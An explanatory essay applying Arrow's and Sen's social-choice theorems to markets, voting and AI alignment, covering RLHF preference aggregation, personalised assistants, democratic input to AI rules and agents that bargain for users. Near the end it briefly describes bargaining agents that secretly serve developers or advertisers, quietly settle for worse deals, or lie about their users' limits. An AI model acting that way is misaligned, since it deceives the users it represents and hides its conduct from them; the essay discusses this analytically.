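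Arrow's theorem assumes that utility cannot be compared between people. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* quotes his statement that, without such comparisons, the only satisfactory methods are "either imposed or dictatorial". ("Imposed" means that the social ranking ignores what people want.) The economist Amartya Sen showed that the theorem still holds even if each person reports how strongly she feels on a private scale, as long as nobody can compare one person's scale with another's. *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments* extends most of the known results about possible rules, with and without such comparisons, to economic settings.

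Money gives everyone a common scale. In the earlier example, total offers of 350 for the warm style and 130 for the blunt one give a clear ranking. A third style would have its own total, and the three totals could not form a cycle in which each style beats one of the others and loses to the other. But this works only while everyone's wealth stays fixed, and many economic decisions change what people own and therefore what they can offer.

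### When everyone could be compensated, in both directions

Arrow pointed to this problem when he described the market's failure of rationality as the well-known crossing of "community indifference curves". Such a curve shows all the combinations of goods that could be divided so that everybody is exactly as well off as they are now.

Suppose Ruth and Sam are the only two people in an economy that produces coffee and tea. Ruth likes a packet of coffee as much as two packets of tea, so she scores what she gets at 2 points per packet of coffee and 1 per packet of tea. Sam's tastes are the reverse. The scores only show how each person ranks their own possibilities, and the example doesn't rely on comparing Ruth's scores with Sam's.

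| | Ruth gets | Sam gets | Ruth's score | Sam's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy X (12 coffee, 6 tea) | 2 coffee | 10 coffee, 6 tea | 4 | 22 |
| Economy Y (6 coffee, 12 tea) | 6 coffee, 10 tea | 2 tea | 22 | 4 |
| X's goods, divided differently | 12 coffee | 6 tea | 24 | 12 |
| Y's goods, divided differently | 6 coffee | 12 tea | 12 | 24 |

Moving the economy from X to Y would make Ruth better off and Sam worse off. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. The move to Y passes this test, because Y's goods could be divided to give Ruth 12 and Sam 24, which is better for both than X. But moving back from Y to X also passes, because X's goods could be divided to give Ruth 24 and Sam 12, which is better for both than Y.

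The test reverses itself because most of the goods in each economy belong to the person whose tastes they suit less. For example, X has plenty of coffee, but most of it belongs to Sam, who prefers tea. Each economy lies above the community indifference curve that passes through the other, so the two curves must cross.

Ranking the two economies by market prices leads to the same kind of reversal. At X, tea costs twice as much as coffee, because Sam owns most of the goods and that is how he values them. In packets of coffee, X's goods are worth 12 + 2 × 6 = 24 and Y's are worth 6 + 2 × 12 = 30. At Y, coffee costs twice as much as tea, so in packets of tea, X's goods are worth 30 and Y's are worth 24. Whichever economy Ruth and Sam are in, the other economy's goods are worth more at current prices.

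This is a serious problem for Denis's suggestion, and he anticipated it when he said his argument would have to explain what was wrong with Arrow's point about crossing curves. Prices let people compare offers within one distribution of wealth, but they don't give them a fixed scale for comparing one distribution with another.

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky, who had discovered the reversal, proposed that a change should count as an improvement only if the move back fails the test. His rule avoids the contradiction here because it leaves the two options unranked, so it doesn't supply the complete ranking that Arrow required.

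The example is an objection to using market values to rank whole economies. It is a weaker objection to Buchanan, because he only needs the market to let Ruth and Sam trade what they own.

### Selecting an allocation without ranking the rest

Economists describe the result of such trading as a competitive equilibrium. People start with endowments, which are what they own before trading. An equilibrium consists of prices and the resulting allocation. Each person takes the prices as given, and at those prices people want to buy exactly what others want to sell. Under standard assumptions, the allocation is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

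Suppose there are 18 packets of coffee and 18 of tea, and give Ruth and Sam tastes that are less one-sided than before. Ruth now always spends two thirds of her budget on coffee and Sam always spends two thirds of his on tea. The table shows the equilibrium for two different sets of endowments:

| Ruth starts with | Sam starts with | Price of one coffee | Ruth ends with | Sam ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
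| 9 coffee, 9 tea | 9 coffee, 9 tea | 1 tea | 12 coffee, 6 tea | 6 coffee, 12 tea |
| 12 coffee, 18 tea | 6 coffee | 1.5 tea | 16 coffee, 12 tea | 2 coffee, 6 tea |

Both final allocations are Pareto efficient. Ruth prefers the one in the bottom row and Sam the one in the top row. Trading from equal endowments leads to the top row, and trading from the other endowments leads just as reliably to the bottom row, so the result of trading doesn't show which allocation is better for the two of them. Some economies have several equilibria for the same endowments, and then the theory doesn't determine which one will occur.

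Arrow's theorem can apply even to a procedure that only chooses options and doesn't rank them, because choices can reveal a ranking. If a shopper picks tea whenever she is offered both tea and coffee, we can tell that she ranks tea above coffee. Arrow proved a similar result for groups, which Le Breton and Weymark restate. It concerns procedures that can choose from any finite menu of options. If some options are removed from a menu but any of the chosen ones remain, the procedure must choose exactly those chosen ones from the shorter menu. Any procedure that meets these conditions behaves as if it followed a social ordering, so the impossibility theorem applies to it.

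This argument doesn't apply to markets, because a market doesn't choose between just two allocations. Given what Ruth and Sam own, trade selects from all the ways to divide 36 packets, and it can't be limited to the top and bottom rows. Le Breton and Weymark report that for procedures that choose only from such full ranges of options, Arrow's conditions, restated for choices, contradict each other in many economic settings but not all. *Social Choice with Analytic Preferences* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2000) identifies settings in which no satisfactory ranking exists but a procedure that only chooses can meet even strengthened versions of the conditions. It doesn't follow that competitive equilibrium is such a procedure.

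A market equilibrium can violate the version of independence for choices, which says that only preferences for feasible options should matter. Suppose a market gives Ruth all 18 packets of coffee that exist. This is an equilibrium only if she would not want to buy a nineteenth at the going price, even though there isn't one. Arrow's premise that the market satisfies independence is therefore less secure than he made it sound.

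Buchanan had a better argument when he said that market choices are consistent. If every exchange benefits both parties and affects nobody else, no series of exchanges can lead back to where it started, because the traders would have to be both better off than they were and exactly as well off. Majority voting can lead back to where it started because each new majority can make the minority worse off.

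But real markets sometimes affect bystanders. For example, when only one style of assistant could survive at a time, each new provider took customers its rival needed, so the three styles displaced one another in the same cycle as in the votes.

### Arrow's theorem with economic preferences

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for all possible preferences, but economists usually assume that each person cares only about her own goods, wants more of them, and likes a mixture of two bundles at least as much as the worse one. Nobody with such preferences would rather have three packets of each drink than four. Some of the rankings that the proof relies on therefore never occur, so a satisfactory social ordering might be possible.

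Arrow thought his theorem covered this case too, but Le Breton and Weymark explain that his reasoning contained a mistake. The original version of the theorem assumed only that people could rank some set of three options in any order. The economist Julian Blau showed in 1957 that this assumption was not enough to prove the theorem.

Later researchers repaired the argument by looking for sets of three allocations that people can still rank in any order. For example, depending on her tastes, Ruth might rank these three bundles in any order: 5 coffee and 1 tea, 2 of each, and 1 coffee and 5 tea. If everyone faces three bundles like these, Arrow's original proof applies, so one person must be a dictator over those three allocations. Two sets that share a pair of allocations must have the same dictator, because two people who disagree about that pair cannot both get their way. By linking enough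 overlapping sets, researchers can often show that one person dictates almost everywhere.

In 1983 Kim Border found a rule for economic preferences that has no dictator and meets all Arrow's other conditions. Its two-person version puts allocations in which both Sam and Ruth get something first, in Sam's order of preference. Next come allocations in which only Ruth gets anything, in her order of preference, and then those in which only Sam does. An allocation that leaves both with nothing comes last. Sam is not a dictator, because he would rather have everything than nothing, but the rule ranks giving everything to Ruth above giving everything to him.

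But this is hardly a fair compromise. Among allocations that give both people something, the rule always ranks it better to take more from Ruth and give it to Sam, however little that leaves her. No such allocation is best, because Sam could always be given half of what she has left. If we consider only allocations in which everyone gets something, Sam is a full dictator and Arrow's theorem applies again.

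The proof is harder when the total amount of each good is fixed. If Ruth and Sam share 6 coffees and 6 teas, the three bundles that Ruth could rank in any order leave Sam with 1 coffee and 5 teas, 4 of each, or 5 coffees and 1 tea. Sam can't rank 4 of each last, because it has more of both drinks than an even mixture of the other two. *Arrow's Theorem for Economic Domains and Edgeworth Hyperboxes* (Bordes, Campbell and Le Breton, 1995) proves that the theorem still holds for such economies. According to Le Breton and Weymark, any rule that meets the other conditions has a dictator over all allocations that give everybody some of each good.

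There is an exception when everyone always has the same tastes. A rule can then rank an equal division first and everything else as Ruth would. It meets all the remaining conditions, but Ruth decides every comparison that doesn't involve the equal division. Le Breton and Weymark conclude that restricting preferences to economic ones is not a satisfactory way to avoid Arrow's problem. So if a market avoids the problem, it must do so by not ranking allocations.

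### Traders who hide what they want

Even a procedure that only selects an allocation can reward people for lying about their preferences. Suppose Ruth and Sam each start with 9 packets of coffee and 9 of tea, and report their tastes to someone who works out the equilibrium. If both are honest, Ruth ends up with 12 coffees and 6 teas. To check whether she could do better, we can measure her satisfaction as coffee × coffee × tea, which is one formula that would lead her to spend two thirds of her budget on coffee. When both are honest, her satisfaction is 12 × 12 × 6 = 864.

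Now suppose Ruth claims to spend only half her budget on coffee. Demand for coffee appears weaker, and its price falls from 1 tea to about 0.71. She gets 10.8 coffees and about 7.7 teas, and her satisfaction rises to about 900. Sam, who sells her the coffee, is worse off than if she had told the truth.

In 1972 the economist Leonid Hurwicz studied procedures for small exchange economies that always produce a Pareto-efficient allocation and never leave anyone worse off than if she had refused to trade. He proved that under any such procedure, someone will sometimes gain by misreporting her preferences. In a market with thousands of buyers and thousands of sellers, one person's report barely moves the price, so she has little to gain by lying. The problem is therefore most serious in markets with a few large buyers or sellers.

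Voting has a similar weakness. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that any voting rule that has three or more possible winners and doesn't use chance either has a dictator or sometimes rewards people for voting dishonestly. Arrow's theorem may not apply to markets, because they don't produce a ranking, but that gives traders no better reason to be honest than voters have.

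### Who decides what people own?

Buchanan's market avoids Arrow's theorem in a narrow sense. Once ownership is settled, people can trade to an efficient allocation without anyone ranking the alternatives for the whole group. But Arrow was right that this process yields no social ordering, so we need some other procedure to decide whether Ruth should have started with 9 packets of tea or 18.

If people decide how to divide wealth by majority vote, the result is again a cycle. Suppose three people vote on how to divide 12 units of wealth, and each wants as much as possible for herself. A division of 6, 6 and 0 loses to 0, 8 and 4, because the second and third people both gain. That division loses to 4, 0 and 8, because the first and third people gain. But 4, 0 and 8 loses to 6, 6 and 0, because the first and second people gain. Every possible division loses to some other, because two people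 can always vote to take something from the third.

Arrow noted in 1963 that Buchanan and Tullock themselves strongly emphasized choosing a constitution, which is a decision for the whole group. Requiring unanimity for the division of wealth would stop the circle, but it would also protect any existing division, even one that gives all 12 units to one person.

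## Does letting each user choose remove the impossibility for AI?

Three people dividing 12 units of wealth could never settle on a division, because whatever one gained, another lost. Users choosing a style of assistant are in an easier position, since one can pick the warm style without taking anything from a neighbour who picks the blunt one.

### A list of who uses what

We can describe the outcome for the hundred users as a list of the style each one has. With three styles, there are more than 10^47 possible lists. Suppose every style is on sale whatever its fixed costs, and each user chooses her own style and cares only about which one she gets. She is then indifferent between any two lists that give her the same style.

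If each user picks her favourite, the resulting list of styles is Pareto efficient, because any change to it would give at least one user a style she likes less. In fact, no user prefers any other list. Nobody gains by lying about her tastes, since a user who asks for a style she doesn't want gets it.

Arrow's theorem still applies to anyone who tries to rank all the lists. Three of the lists give everybody the same style, and the users rank these three just as they ranked the styles, so majority preferences still form a cycle. Any rule for ranking the lists that meets Arrow's other conditions makes one person a dictator over at least these three. But the users don't need such a ranking, because all hundred rank the same list first.

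The users agree on that list only because what they care about is limited. Arrow required a rule to work for any preferences, including those of a user who minds what her neighbour uses. Without that condition, the users don't need a social ordering.

### When one person's entry affects another's

A hard limit on a model applies to all its users, so they can't choose separately whether it refuses a request. Only two lists are possible, one in which every user has the refusal and one in which none does. The limit may also protect people outside the hundred, who have no entry on any list.

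Shared training also links the entries. A provider could learn a separate reward model for each user, but Halpern and colleagues explain that this is infeasible because each user supplies so few judgments. Current methods instead learn a small set of common components from everybody's data and estimate how much weight each user gives to each. A user with ordinary tastes may get a close match from a handful of judgments. But no weighting will give a user a quality that none of the components captures, and the components depend on what other people wanted.

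Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, compare separate AI systems to diners who disagree about where to eat and each go to their favourite restaurant. They list three drawbacks. Splitting may divide people unnecessarily. It may not fit existing institutions, as when a national government wants one system for all its citizens. And AI systems, unlike restaurants, may have to deal with each other. If a tenant's assistant and a landlord's assistant negotiate the rent, the tenant has reason to care how ruthless the landlord's assistant is.

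### Prude, Lewd and the unfiltered companion

People may also care which AI others use, even when it does them no material harm. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from the common complaint that majority voting is illiberal because it could stop you from having pink walls if most people would rather see white ones. His minimal requirement for liberty was that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes that differ only in something private to them. He proved that no procedure can guarantee even this if it must also respect every unanimous preference and work for all possible preferences.

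Sen's example has two characters, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Econlib gives their rankings in a table, and the same rankings can be applied to AI. Suppose a provider has one place left in the trial of an unfiltered companion, a chatbot that will talk about sex without restraint. The place can go to Prude, Lewd or no one.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
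|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | No one | Prude | Lewd |
| Lewd | Prude | Lewd | No one |

Prude would like nobody to use the companion, but would sooner use it himself than let Lewd be corrupted further. Lewd would enjoy it, but would enjoy even more the thought of Prude having to use it. Three comparisons then produce a circle:

1. Prude decides about his own use. He prefers no one to himself, so "no one" ranks above "Prude".
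2. Lewd decides about his own use. He prefers himself to no one, so "Lewd" ranks above "no one".
3. Both prefer Prude to Lewd, so "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".

Whatever the provider does, it overrides either one man's choice about his own life or a preference both men share. Sen's result is harder to escape than Arrow's theorem in one respect, because Sen did not assume independence or a full social ordering, only a procedure that can always select something.

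The circle may look like a result of having only one place, since a provider can easily give a chatbot to both men. But the conflict survives with unlimited copies. There are now four outcomes, and the table shows how each man might rank them, with 1 as the best:

| | Lewd abstains | Lewd uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Prude abstains | Prude 1, Lewd 4 | Prude 3, Lewd 3 |
| Prude uses it | Prude 2, Lewd 2 | Prude 4, Lewd 1 |

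Prude does better by abstaining whatever Lewd does, and Lewd does better by using the companion whatever Prude does. They therefore end up in the top right cell, the third choice of each, although both prefer the bottom left cell. Separate choice was efficient for the hundred users, who were indifferent to one another's assistants, but it is inefficient here because Prude and Lewd each care what the other does.

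### Waiving, limiting and trading rights

Allan Gibbard, who also proved the theorem about dishonest voting, answered Sen in 1974 by letting people waive their rights. Karni calls these "alienable" rights in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*. In the example of the single place, if Prude insists on his right to keep it empty, Lewd can use his own right to take the place. Prude likes that outcome least, so he does better to waive his right. Lewd has no reason to waive his, because an empty place is the worst outcome for him. Once Prude waives his right, the circle disappears and Prude gets the companion.

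This makes rights and unanimity compatible by weakening the rights. *The Distribution of Rights in Society* finds Gibbard's proposal not completely satisfactory, but it also weakens what counts as a right. One worry is that, under a rule of this kind, Prude's ranking can imply that he ought to waive his right even if he never agrees to. Few users would accept a provider that switched on an unfiltered companion because it had calculated that the alternative would upset them more.

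The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued instead, also in 1974, that people use their rights to fix certain features of the world, not to rank outcomes, and that any collective choice is limited to what remains possible. Prude's refusal rules out "Prude", and Lewd's acceptance rules out "no one". Only "Lewd" remains, so there is nothing left to rank and no circle. Nozick's solution is closest to how a personal setting works, because a user's choice stands whatever her neighbours think of it. However, it overrides the unanimous preference, since both men would rather Prude had the companion. Mihai Ungureanu argues that Sen's framework cannot represent Nozick's limits, and that Nozick's solution is inconsistent with his own theory of natural rights.

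Prude and Lewd could also start from Nozick's outcome and sign a contract in which Prude promises to use the companion and Lewd promises not to. Both would gain, and each would have given up his right willingly. This is the natural reply for someone who values markets because they rest on consent.

In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Sen answered that the agreed result is itself illiberal. The man who dislikes the companion has to use it, and the man who would enjoy it goes without, because each wants to control the other's life. Sen later suggested in *Rights* (1996) that the paradox can change how we interpret "preference" and "unanimity". If a shared preference comes only from meddling, it may not deserve the authority economists usually give to unanimous agreement.

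The contract would also be hard to enforce. After signing, Prude would rather not use the companion, and Lewd would rather get a copy of his own. Someone would have to read Prude's conversations to check that he was keeping his promise. This is a strong practical objection to trade in this case, but it doesn't settle whether trade is acceptable in principle, because a defender can reply that stopping two willing adults from making a harmless contract is also illiberal.

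Buchanan joined this debate in 1996 with a paper in *Analyse & Kritik*, as Erasmo recounts in *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal*. Dennis Mueller's contribution, *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996), examines where the rights come from. If members of a community choose which actions to protect when they write their constitution, and choose well, conflicts like this one should be rare and do little harm. That seems right for an assistant's tone, since hardly anyone has strong feelings about how bluntly a stranger's chatbot talks. It is less reassuring about sexual or political content, which many people do feel strongly about.

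Another standard way to escape the impossibility is to restrict the range of preferences, as *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* notes. A provider cannot make Prude stop caring about Lewd, but it can choose what to ask him. If it asks what assistants in general should do, it collects his opinion of Lewd's assistant and may act on it. Asking only what he wants from his own assistant avoids this, but it also leaves out the preference of the pensioner who wants other people's assistants to refuse to write scam messages. Both preferences are about what someone else's assistant does, so to count hers and ignore his, the provider has to decide which effects on other people matter, and it cannot determine that from their rankings.

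### Applying the theorems to training

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied both theorems to RLHF by treating the raters as voters and stretches of conversation as the options. Arrow's theorem then implies that any method of combining ratings that meets all the other conditions gives a single rater all the authority. Mishra concluded from Sen's theorem that no democratic method can respect every user's private preferences, and that any model trained by RLHF will suit each user badly in some way.

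Mishra's illustration of Sen's theorem doesn't work. Two raters consider three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). From best to worst, rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting their rights puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and that this conflicts with what they jointly prefer. But those two comparisons give the order 2, 3, 1, which fits the raters' only shared preference, 3 over 1. There would be a conflict if both raters preferred 1 to 2, but B ranks 1 last.

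Sen's theorem still holds, as the Prude and Lewd example shows, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Mishra's. It proves that every procedure fails for some combinations of preferences, not that every user of every model must lose something. If each student has a separate version of an assistant, a student who wants hers to avoid racist language, one of Mishra's examples, can have that without overriding anyone.

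Mishra's two recommendations don't depend on the faulty example. The first is for developers to publish the voting rule they use to combine ratings, so that outsiders can compare models. The second is "narrow" alignment, which means fitting models to particular groups or tasks. Narrow alignment helps most when people disagree mainly across groups, because the developer still has to combine the preferences of people within a group that shares a model.

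Conitzer and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from Arrow. To avoid dictators and vetoes when combining rankings, they say, one has to weaken independence, and once that condition goes, many usable rules remain. These rules can disagree, as in their example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

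A Borda count picks C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and transfers those ballots to their next choice, so A beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs resolves a majority cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, which here is A's over B, so B wins. Since each option wins under some respectable rule, a developer has good reason to choose its rule deliberately and disclose it.

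### How training differs from an election

Voters choose from a short list of candidates, but Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that the alternatives in training are settings of a model's many parameters, which nobody could list on a ballot.

Halpern and colleagues identify two further differences. The first is that a reward model must generalise to new answers, new prompts and people who took no part in the rating. It uses one set of parameters to score every answer, so the score of one answer depends on the scores of others, and this can violate even the Pareto condition.

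As a deliberately crude example, suppose a reward model can measure only an answer's length, and its score is the length multiplied by a number that training chooses. A prompt has three answers: a good one of ten lines, a good one of one line and a faulty one of two lines. Every rater ranks the ten-line answer first, the one-line answer second and the faulty answer last. In two of the three comparisons, the better answer is also much longer, so the best fit under the Bradley–Terry formula multiplies length by a positive number, about 0.39. The faulty answer then scores 0.78 and the good one-line answer 0.39, even though every rater preferred the one-line answer.

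Real reward models measure far more than length, but Halpern and colleagues report proofs that the same failure can occur with richer models. They add that perfect unanimity is rare in practice. Every standard voting rule passes this test, so the failure means a developer cannot assume that a trained approximation of a voting rule keeps the rule's good properties.

The second difference is that users interact with the final language model, not the reward model, and the last stage of training can magnify small gaps between scores. For the hundred raters, the warm answer scored only about 0.06 higher than the blunt one. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised account, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by an exponential of its score. If the three answers start out equally likely and the multiplier is exp(50 × score), the final model gives the warm answer more than 95%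 of the time. An election that close would also have a single winner, but the voters, unlike the raters, would know they were choosing one.

Raters are also often a poor sample of the public. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a model trained on the pooled judgments of unrepresentative contractors does not represent society's preferences. The survey lists personalisation among the alternatives that make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but describes some of this work as not yet settled practice.

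### A perfect rule and an acceptable one

Arrow, Sen and Gibbard each proved that no procedure can combine certain good properties for every possible set of preferences. A developer needs a procedure that works tolerably for the preferences people are likely to have. An and Du note that worst-case results can be too pessimistic, because they rule out procedures that do well on realistic data. Learned procedures, however, may do well on that data but fail badly when people's preferences change or people start to manipulate the procedures.

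A rule can meet the formal conditions and still be unacceptable. Mishra observes that a rule giving all the power to two raters would technically have no dictator, yet nobody would call it democratic.

An imperfect rule may be good enough to discourage dishonest ratings. Conitzer and colleagues imagine someone who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two other people to give it 6. If the developer averages the ratings, her honest rating produces a 5, but she can lower the result to 4, closer to her own view, by reporting 0. If the developer takes the median, the result is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0, so she gains nothing by lying. The median removes her reason to lie only if all she wants is a result close to her own rating. If she wants one answer to beat another, she may still have a reason to exaggerate.

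Cycles also have a tolerable solution, which is to choose at random among the options in the cycle. Nash learning from human feedback does this by looking for a mixture of answers that no alternative would beat on average. For the hundred users, that mixture, called a "maximal lottery", is 60% blunt, 30% cautious and 10% warm. Against a model that is always warm, for example, the blunt answers win by 30 votes and the cautious ones lose by 60, so the mixture ties on average (0.6 × 30 − 0.3 × 60 = 0).

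Halpern and colleagues point out that such a lottery keeps a record of the disagreement instead of breaking the circle at an arbitrary point. It appeals when people want varied answers, such as ideas for a story. It suits tone less well, since most users would prefer any of the three styles to an assistant that changed its manner from one answer to the next. It would be useless for a hard limit, because if a model refused a dangerous request 60% of the time, someone who asked five times would have a 92% chance of getting help.

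A vote on a single hard limit usually needs none of this, because there are only two options, to keep it or to drop it, and majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions. The difficulty returns when limits depend on one another. Suppose three equally large groups vote on three rules for a companion chatbot, and the provider can tell adults from children only by asking for proof of age:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Majority |
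|---|---|---|---|---|
| It must never give sexual content to a child | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The provider must not ask for proof of age | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adults may have sexual content | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each group's answers are consistent, but the provider cannot carry out all three majority decisions at once. It could instead let people vote on the three groups' packages, but with three options, majority preferences may again form a cycle in which each package loses to another. Or it could treat the protection of children as fixed and let people vote only on how to achieve it. Every group could then accept a consistent policy, but people would no longer vote on the most important of the three decisions.

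## Which AI decisions suit a market and which a vote?

Someone has to decide which questions about a chatbot go to a vote, which stay off the ballot and which each user settles for herself. Buchanan thought people could make that decision only by voting, as with decisions about redistributing wealth. Buyers cannot make it in a market, because each buyer chooses only for herself, and the question is whether everyone should choose for themselves.

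Buchanan expected people who care most about individual freedom to choose the market, and people who care most about general welfare to lean towards a ballot, unless they think, as utilitarians do, that each person's own choices are the best guide to general welfare. Self-interest can also favour a ballot, whatever a person's ideals. The job applicants who would each buy an assistant that exaggerates their experience would do better by voting to take that choice out of the market. Buchanan thought voters would take a choice out of the market only where separate choices caused enough harm to justify the loss of freedom.

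Most AI behaviour has never been through such a vote. Providers decide which settings to offer, within the limits of the law.

### Limits set together, settings chosen alone

A common proposal is for people to set limits collectively and for each user to choose freely within them. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) set out an early version. OpenAI wanted each user to be able to customise ChatGPT "up to limits defined by society", even if that produced answers the company strongly disagreed with. It thought limits were necessary because unlimited customisation could help malicious users and create sycophantic assistants. It also wrote that setting all the limits itself would break its commitment to avoid undue concentration of power.

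OpenAI also wanted people to decide on many defaults collectively. Suppose only one in five of the hundred users ever opens the settings, regardless of which style they prefer. A cautious default would then leave 64 people with a style that isn't their favourite, while a blunt default would leave 44. The blunt default would therefore give 20 more people their favourite style, even though all three styles are available to everyone.

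In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in setting AI's rules democratically, within legal limits. A year later, the company published the first draft of its Model Spec and asked for public comments, as Crowley (2024) reported in *OpenAI wants your say in how its AI models behave*. By August 2025, OpenAI was asking the public to help shape its defaults, and said that the limits of personalisation should reflect a wide range of views.

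But OpenAI still writes the final rules, and Anthropic wrote its own constitution. So providers set most of the limits that the proposal would have society set, and legislators set the rest.

A provider could reply that it can correct a dangerous rule within days, while a public vote might take months. It could also ask which society should vote, since ChatGPT has users in many countries with different laws. Those are good reasons for a company to act first in an emergency, but weaker reasons for it to keep the final say over limits that it has years to discuss.

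### Agents that bargain for their users

Séb Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, proposes leaving many more decisions to private agreement. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who, like Buchanan and Tullock, thought people could settle external effects privately if bargaining were cheap. Bargaining is usually expensive because people have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier thinks AI agents acting for each person could do all this for almost nothing.

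In one of his examples, a family with an asthmatic child sets a high price for diesel fumes on their street, and a delivery truck's agent must either pay it or choose another route. A government ban would treat trivial and urgent journeys alike, whereas agents could waive the charge for a woman on her way to hospital to give birth.

Some invented numbers show what this requires. Suppose the truck's fumes do 1 unit of harm to each of ten households, and a detour would cost its owner 6. The detour is better overall, since it prevents 10 units of harm. The table shows what the truck does, depending on who starts with the legal right:

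| | Households have a right to clean air | Truck has a right to use the street |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining costs nothing | Detours | Detours, and the households pay at least 6 |
| Bargaining costs each household 0.5 | Detours | Uses the street |
| Households can afford only 0.4 each | Detours | Uses the street |

In the top row, the truck takes the detour no matter who has the right, but the right determines who pays. In the middle row, the deal would save 4 units but cost 5 to arrange, so nobody makes it. If agents cut that cost to 0.05 per household, the deal would go ahead. Cutting the cost of bargaining doesn't help in the bottom row, because the households can raise only 4 units between them. If they had a right to clean air, they could refuse to let the truck through, though families short of cash might sell that right for less than the harm they suffer.

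Krier accepts most of this. He calls the starting allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality", and would begin with existing law and change it through democratic politics. He also wants equal votes, not money, to settle questions about a community's values. He would still leave less to collective decisions than most regulators do.

Krier also recognises that one person can block a deal by demanding an absurd price. He suggests that homeowners facing a developer each enter the lowest payment they would accept, and that software turn these figures into one offer that pays everyone the same. He says nobody would gain by exaggerating, because a false figure could only stop the deal, but that depends on how the software sets the payment. Suppose nine owners would accept 2, the tenth would accept 3, and the developer would pay up to 60 in total. If all ten must agree and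 the software picks the lowest payment they would all accept, each gets 3. If the tenth owner claims to need 5, the total rises from 30 to 50, the deal still goes ahead, and he gets 2 more by lying. Krier's other safeguard, a recurring fee based on the price each person claims, would make this less attractive.

The agents must also be loyal to the people they represent. Obadia (2026), in a research programme for the British funding agency ARIA, imagines agents as "our faithful representatives". But companies will design these agents and profit from them. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect the results to depend on whether an agent works within one platform or across several. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) calls developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals" because an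 agent may serve their interests as well as its user's.

Krier answers that users will abandon disloyal agents if switching is very easy. That works if a user can detect disloyalty and take everything the agent has learned about her to a new one. She may never suspect an agent that settles for 5% less than it could have got, because she doesn't see the deals it could have made.

A commenter on the Cosmos Institute's blog, which published the essay, worried that rich people's agents would be more capable and could outwit everyone else's. Krier proposes public funding for a basic agent, much as the state pays for public defenders. This would let everyone take part, but a basic agent might still lose to an expensive one.

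Harm is also harder to price when people disagree about how large it is. *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) argues that traditional Coasean bargaining falters under uncertainty and disagreement. Nobody knows how ten years of talking to a flattering assistant affects a teenager, whereas families may know how diesel fumes affect an asthmatic child. Bargaining also cannot set the rules for the bargaining agents themselves. If agents may lie about what their users would accept, neither side has reason to believe the other's promise to stop.

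### Local norms and public decisions

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that communities should shape the norms of the AI systems they use. They reject the assumption that people with enough information and time for discussion would agree on one set of values. In their view, societies hold together despite lasting disagreement because they have courts, customs and other ways of managing conflict.

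They argue that a single assistant for every setting has to be bland. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a company's technical support assistant. If the developer doesn't know where people will use a model, it has to make the model suitable for the strictest setting. Specialised assistants could be more useful even if they were no more intelligent.

A local norm is still a collective decision for the people it covers. If the hundred users lived in three communities sorted by favourite style, each community could adopt its own and nobody would be outvoted. But three local votes would disappoint as many people as one general vote if each community had the same mix of tastes as the whole hundred. Local decisions therefore work best where people with similar preferences already live or work together, or can easily move to a community that suits them.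 A teenager who disagrees with her religious school about what its assistant may discuss usually can't easily change schools.

Communities also affect outsiders. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They want overlapping authorities, from app developers to regulators, to manage such conflicts. They also note that a community can benefit from other people's costly safety measures without adopting any itself. They accept that local customs must respect "broader societal constraints", so someone still has to set those constraints for everyone.

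Conitzer and colleagues want developers to make collective decisions openly, using methods from the study of voting. They expect this to be fairer, more widely accepted and more accurate on factual questions. Ideally, they would consider everyone a system affects, not just its users, and have others speak for small children.

How accurate a vote is depends on who votes. If 101 people judge a factual question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. That falls to about 2% if each person has a 40% chance. A diverse group may therefore be good at noticing that an answer omits something important but bad at judging whether a laboratory method is dangerous. Conitzer and colleagues raise the possibility of giving experienced evaluators more weight, but people would then have to agree on who counts as experienced.

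### A government that buys on political terms

A government can also use its purchases to influence how AI behaves. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Donald Trump signed on 23 July, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy, objectivity and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

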